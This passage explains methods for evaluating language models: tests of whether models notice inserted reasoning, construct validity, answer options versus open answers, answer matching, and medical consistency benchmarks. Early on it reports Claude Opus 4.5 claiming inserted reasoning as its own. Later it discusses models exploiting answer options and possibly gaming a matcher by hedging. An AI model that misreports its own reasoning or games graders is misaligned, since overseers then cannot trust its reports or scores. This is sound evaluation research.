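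The published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 also show how far the two measures from the start of this section can separate.

| | Said that text was inserted | Said that all the text was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to its usual preference | 24% | 25% |
| Followed the inserted text or stayed with it | 11% | 40% |

In a quarter of cases, the model went back to its original preference but still claimed the inserted reasoning as its own. A tester who only asked the model whether its reasoning had been edited would have missed that the edits didn't change its choice.

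Unlike the four open models in the study by Napa and colleagues, Claude models may recognise their own style. The Claude models flagged inserted text more often when another model had reworded it without changing its argument. However, Claude's interface doesn't allow edits to its hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the text in a visible block marked as thinking, and the result may not carry over to the real chain of thought. Some evidence also suggests that verdicts can depend on more than style. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers changed the internal record of what a Llama model had intended to write about, and its verdict on whether its text was prefilled changed too.

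Reluctance can't explain every failure. The models in Napa and colleagues' location tests didn't have to report whether an edit had taken place, because that was given, but they still couldn't find deletions or paraphrases. The models probably lack usable evidence of subtle edits like these.

Researchers could look inside a model for evidence that its reasoning was altered, but finding it wouldn't show that the model had detected the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published training stages. Before any training, when the weights were random and the model could hardly have detected anything, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the activations 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in training, the classifier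 was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time.

A two-choice test would reduce the effect of the threshold without access to the model's internals. The tester would show the model two versions of its reasoning, one of them altered, and ask which one it wrote. In the example with one standard deviation of evidence, a model would pick correctly 76% of the time however reluctant it was to answer "yes". Such a test couldn't show how often models mention an alteration without being asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in conversations and asked 14 models only to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement.

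## Do the scores measure understanding?

A model could keep its answers through every disturbance described so far and still not understand the items. To test for understanding, we must first decide what would count as evidence of it. A model that understands the item about the air we breathe should answer nitrogen in every equivalent form of the item, whatever the order or labels of the options, and also when it sees the question without the options. It should also have sound reasons, so that its answer changes when the relevant facts change. For example, if asked which gas makes up most of the air on Mars, it should answer carbon dioxide.

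An ordinary multiple-choice score records one choice in one form of the item, so on its own it provides little of this evidence.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly and need reason to believe a questionnaire measures them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the designers of language-model benchmarks handle this problem. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and found 2,189 candidate papers. GPT-4o mini and then 29 experts narrowed these to 445, and the experts answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

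Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review's coding involved some judgment, and on 46 papers that two experts coded, their agreement after correction for chance was 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

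Suppose that a developer cites a score of 90% on multiple-choice exam questions as evidence that a model understands medicine. Psychologists would check several things:

- Content validity: do the items cover the important parts of medicine?
- Ecological validity: does the task resemble real practice? Patients don't arrive with four possible diagnoses, one of them correct.
- Convergent validity: do models that score well also do well on other measures of medical knowledge, such as written answers?
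- Discriminant validity: is the score independent of unrelated skills, such as spotting the longest option?

The 90% is good evidence that the model will pick the marked option on similar items, but weaker evidence of medical understanding until someone has made these checks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its scientific meaning from a network of related abilities and measures. On this view, researchers can test whether a model's scores fit the pattern this network predicts without first settling whether reasoning exists inside the model.

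### How much do the options add?

Removing the answer options and measuring how far the score falls is a direct check of convergent validity. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) did this on 15 benchmarks with 27 models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3. Most benchmarks had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Open models answered up to about 5,000 questions per benchmark, and the two OpenAI models about 1,000. Each model reasoned in writing, either with the options in view or with only the question.

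Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the answer options than without them, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models, which always write a chain of thought. o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% without the options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

Lucky guesses account for part of the gain. To allow for them, the researchers use the guessing formula from an earlier section. If a model scores $a$ without the options and $s$ with $k$ options, their measure of exploitation is

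$$E = s - \left[a + \frac{1-a}{k}\right].$$

Reasoning models generally had the highest values of $E$, and the three highest among them came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This doesn't show that small models are better at using options, because the maximum possible $E$ is lower for models that score higher without options. On four-option items, the maximum is 17 points for a model that scores 77.34% without options and 37.5 points for one that scores 50%.

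Options help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone given the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 for $x^3 + x = 30$ can try each number and find that 3 works, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. A model can also calculate a wrong result and pick the nearest option. This explained about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

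Raman and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. They had models reason about the question without the options, then showed them the options and allowed only a letter in reply. This is hard to arrange for many reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

The gap of 30 to 40 points is probably overstated, because the program that graded the free-text answers compared numbers and formulas strictly and penalized excess precision. If the reference answer was 2.9 and the model wrote 2.887, the program marked it wrong, though the same model would have picked 2.9 from a list. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a language model to grade open answers from five models and found that their MMLU scores were only 9.2 points higher with multiple choice. The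 models and questions also differed, so grading may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps.

### Answer matching on one item

A fair comparison needs a grader that can recognize a correct answer in different words. In answer matching, as Chandak and colleagues describe it, a language model does this job:

1. Show the tested model the question without its options.
2. Let it write an answer.
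3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer and the written answer.
4. Ask the matcher only whether the written answer matches the reference.

A match must contain at least as much information as the reference. It can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1%.

The entropy item from an earlier section is an example. A 14-gram sample of nitrogen doubles its volume at constant temperature in a reversible expansion, and the task is to find the total change in entropy. The reference answer is 0, because the gas gains about 2.88 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount. Gemma-3 27B calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 J/K, which is wrong under the matching rules.

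When shown the ten options, Gemma did the same calculation, didn't find 2.88 on the list and chose the closest value, 3.2 J/K. It was wrong both times. But a model could have got the multiple-choice version right by picking 0 because it was the only option without a unit, which it could not have done under answer matching.

The item also shows a small flaw in the 1% rule. The matcher is instructed to divide the error by the mean of the two numbers, so when the reference is 0, any other number counts as 200% off, even if it differs only by a rounding error.

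### How well does matching agree with people?

To validate the method, two of the paper's authors graded 800 written answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The graders also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without the answer options and had a single correct answer. The analysis included only the questions that passed both checks, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

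Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. If two graders agree on a share $P_o$ of the answers and mark shares $p$ and $q$ as correct, then

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

If 70% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with a perfect one 70% of the time, but its $\pi$ is about −0.18.

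On both benchmarks, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Language models that judged answers without a reference did worse. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Multiple-choice results agreed least with the human grades.

The same ordering appeared on the hardest problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset whose answers a program can check exactly. The table shows how closely each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's.

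| Method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model labels each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's wording | 0.07 |

In about 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve without answer options. A method can also estimate average accuracy well but grade individual problems wrongly. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often gave credit for problems the model hadn't solved.

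Requiring models to write their answers also changed their rankings. Among 17 models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but small changes on GPQA Diamond mean little because the best model scored about 60% on the 126 remaining questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points.

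Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. All the tested models wrote longer responses when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, found that no option matched their answer, and then tried again or went through the options one by one.

### Where answer matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", for example, has no single answer without the list. DeepSeek v3 rated only about 5,500 of the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions as suitable without options, and human graders then kept 493 of a sample of 800. If that sample was typical, little more than a quarter of the benchmark could be used without options. The questions that were kept also lean toward science and mathematics, with far fewer from law, history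 and psychology. A lower score on them may partly reflect this different mix of subjects, so a tester should compare scores with and without options on the same questions.

Other questions have several valid answers, but the benchmark lists only one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), language models graded 624 answers against references. They accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Models that also received retrieved facts gave much more credit to correct answers missing from the references. A match was therefore fairly trustworthy in this test, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error.

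The matcher's own knowledge can also affect its verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and Kang, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that graders often disregarded a reference that conflicted with their own knowledge. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. If an answer key wrongly listed oxygen for the item about air, a matcher might still accept nitrogen. That would correct the key's mistake, but the score would then depend on the matcher's knowledge, and the same matcher might reject a correct answer on a topic where that knowledge was wrong.

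Finally, models might learn to exploit the matcher. Its instructions allow a response to contain additional possible answers, so "nitrogen, or perhaps oxygen" might pass. Chandak and colleagues did not test such hedging. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matching scores, so that a model that does well only on matching would raise suspicion. They found no sign that matchers favored their own answers, and changing the matcher did not significantly change the rankings.

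### Seven versions of each medical question

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested both consistency and written answers by giving 11 models seven versions of 3,154 medical questions. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, and each had four options, so guessing would score 25% on the standard version. The other five multiple-choice versions moved the correct option to D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three incorrect options, or replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options". In the open version, the model answered a reworded question without options.

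The paper defines two reliability measures. ReAcc is the share of questions a model gets right in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. The table shows averages over the three sources for seven of the models.

| Model | Standard | Open answer | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
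| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4% | 79.9% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6% | 70.6% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 73.1% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 67.5% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

One of the seven versions accounts for much of the drop in ReAcc. ReAcc requires a correct answer in all seven, so it can't exceed a model's accuracy on the hardest one, and GPT-5-mini scored only 64.1% when "none" replaced the correct option. As an earlier section explained, that substitution makes an item harder, so it isn't really an equivalent form. Without it, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc rises to 72.4% and its ReCon to 82.7%, which still leaves inconsistent answers to about one question in six. Extra medical training did not make models more reliable overall.

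All six models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored higher with open answers than on the standard version, and all five larger models scored lower. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that multiple choice often underestimates small models, perhaps because distractors mislead them, and overestimates large ones.

Grading errors could explain part of the small models' gain. A language model matched each open answer to an option, and people agreed with 95.5% of 300 sampled matches. When no option fitted (at most 10% of answers in each source), a second model judged whether the answer was correct anyway. A medical expert fully agreed with about 81% of 200 sampled judgments. If these error rates held for small models and every error helped them, grading errors could add about 6 points. That would be enough to explain Llama-3-8B's 5-point gain but not all of Gemma's 12-point gain.

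This result also conflicts with that of Raman and colleagues, who found that nearly every model, including small ones, did better with the options, even after correcting for guessing. Their strict grading program lowers scores on open questions, while ReMedQA's more lenient graders raise them. Many of the questions Raman and colleagues used were also mathematical, so a model could check the options by calculation, which is rarely possible with a diagnosis. The finding that multiple choice underestimates small models therefore applies to medical questions with lenient grading, and may not hold elsewhere.

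### Right answers, wrong reasons

A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason. On the entropy item, it might answer 0 by applying the rule that a reversible process leaves total entropy unchanged, or by repeating a memorized answer. Its chain of thought may not show which it did, since a chain of thought doesn't always include what influenced the answer.

Changing the question is a better test. If the gas expands freely into a vacuum instead, its surroundings no longer lose entropy, and the total entropy change becomes about 2.88 J/K. A model that understands why the original answer was 0 should change its answer, while a model that memorized 0 might repeat it. One pair of questions proves little, but a benchmark with hundreds of pairs could measure how often a model's answers change when they should. This would complement ReCon, which measures how often answers stay the same when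 they should.

Wrong answers need similar care. The distractor a model chooses, which the first section described as a clue to its mistake, is often misleading, according to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026). Gemma's choice of 3.2 J/K, for example, would look like an arithmetic error in a log of its answers, but its written solution shows that it did the arithmetic correctly and left out the surroundings. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis, since a test is more valid if models fail it because they lack the ability being tested.

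### Recognizing an answer and producing one

*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark on long audio recordings, shows how often the two abilities come apart. Five commercial models answered the same questions in both formats, and a rubric scored the open answers. Leaving aside the 39% of cases with middling open scores, the results as shares of all cases were:

| | Open answer passed | Open answer failed |
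|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

When a model chose the right option, its open answer was therefore good only about half the time, counting only open answers that were clearly good or bad. The 6% is evidence that options can also mislead. On one question about summarizing a recording, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

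Producing an answer can be easier than recognizing one. Chandak and colleagues point out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but checking whether two complicated networks have the same structure can be difficult.

Choosing from a fixed list is also a useful skill. A program that routes complaints to one of five departments has to do this, as does an assistant that picks one of the tools installed on a computer. For such tasks, multiple choice is a fairly direct test, provided that the distractors resemble the real alternatives. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures multiple-choice performance, but they object to using it to measure the ability to produce answers, which is what most users want from a model.

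### When a biased score can still compare models

A tester who only wants to know which of two models is better at producing answers may not need an unbiased score. Write each model's multiple-choice score as its true score $t$ plus a bias $b$ from the format. The measured difference is then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (t_1 - t_2) + (b_1 - b_2).$$

If the multiple-choice format raises both models' scores equally, the gap between them stays the same. If it raises the better model's score more, it exaggerates the lead but leaves the order unchanged. The order reverses only if the format favors the weaker model by more than the true gap between them.

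Sometimes the multiple-choice format biases models' scores by similar enough amounts that their ranking doesn't change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots one day's news questions in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. Free responses scored lower, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking of the models was identical whichever grader was used. In ReMedQA, the five large models also kept the same order. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that the effect of the format depends more on the task than on the model, which may explain these results. However, that study compared ways of presenting and scoring the options and did not test questions without them.

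In other cases the bias differs greatly between models. On one benchmark in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, switching from multiple-choice to open questions raised the measured safety of GPT-5.2 by 2.9 points and that of Claude Opus by 32.9. In ReMedQA, multiple choice nearly doubles GPT-5-mini's lead over Gemma-3-4B, from 18.3 points with open answers to 35.0 on the standard version. Llama-3-8B leads Phi-3.5-mini by 1.4 points on the standard version but trails it by 2.5 with open answers.

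Comparing one model before and after a disturbance is reliable only if the bias stays the same while the model changes. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested this on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to save computation. In all four combinations of model and question set, pruning damaged the ability to write answers more than the ability to choose them. The share of cases in which a pruned model could recognize the answer but not produce it ranged from 28.1% for Qwen3-8B to 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. Multiple-choice scores alone would therefore have understated the damage.
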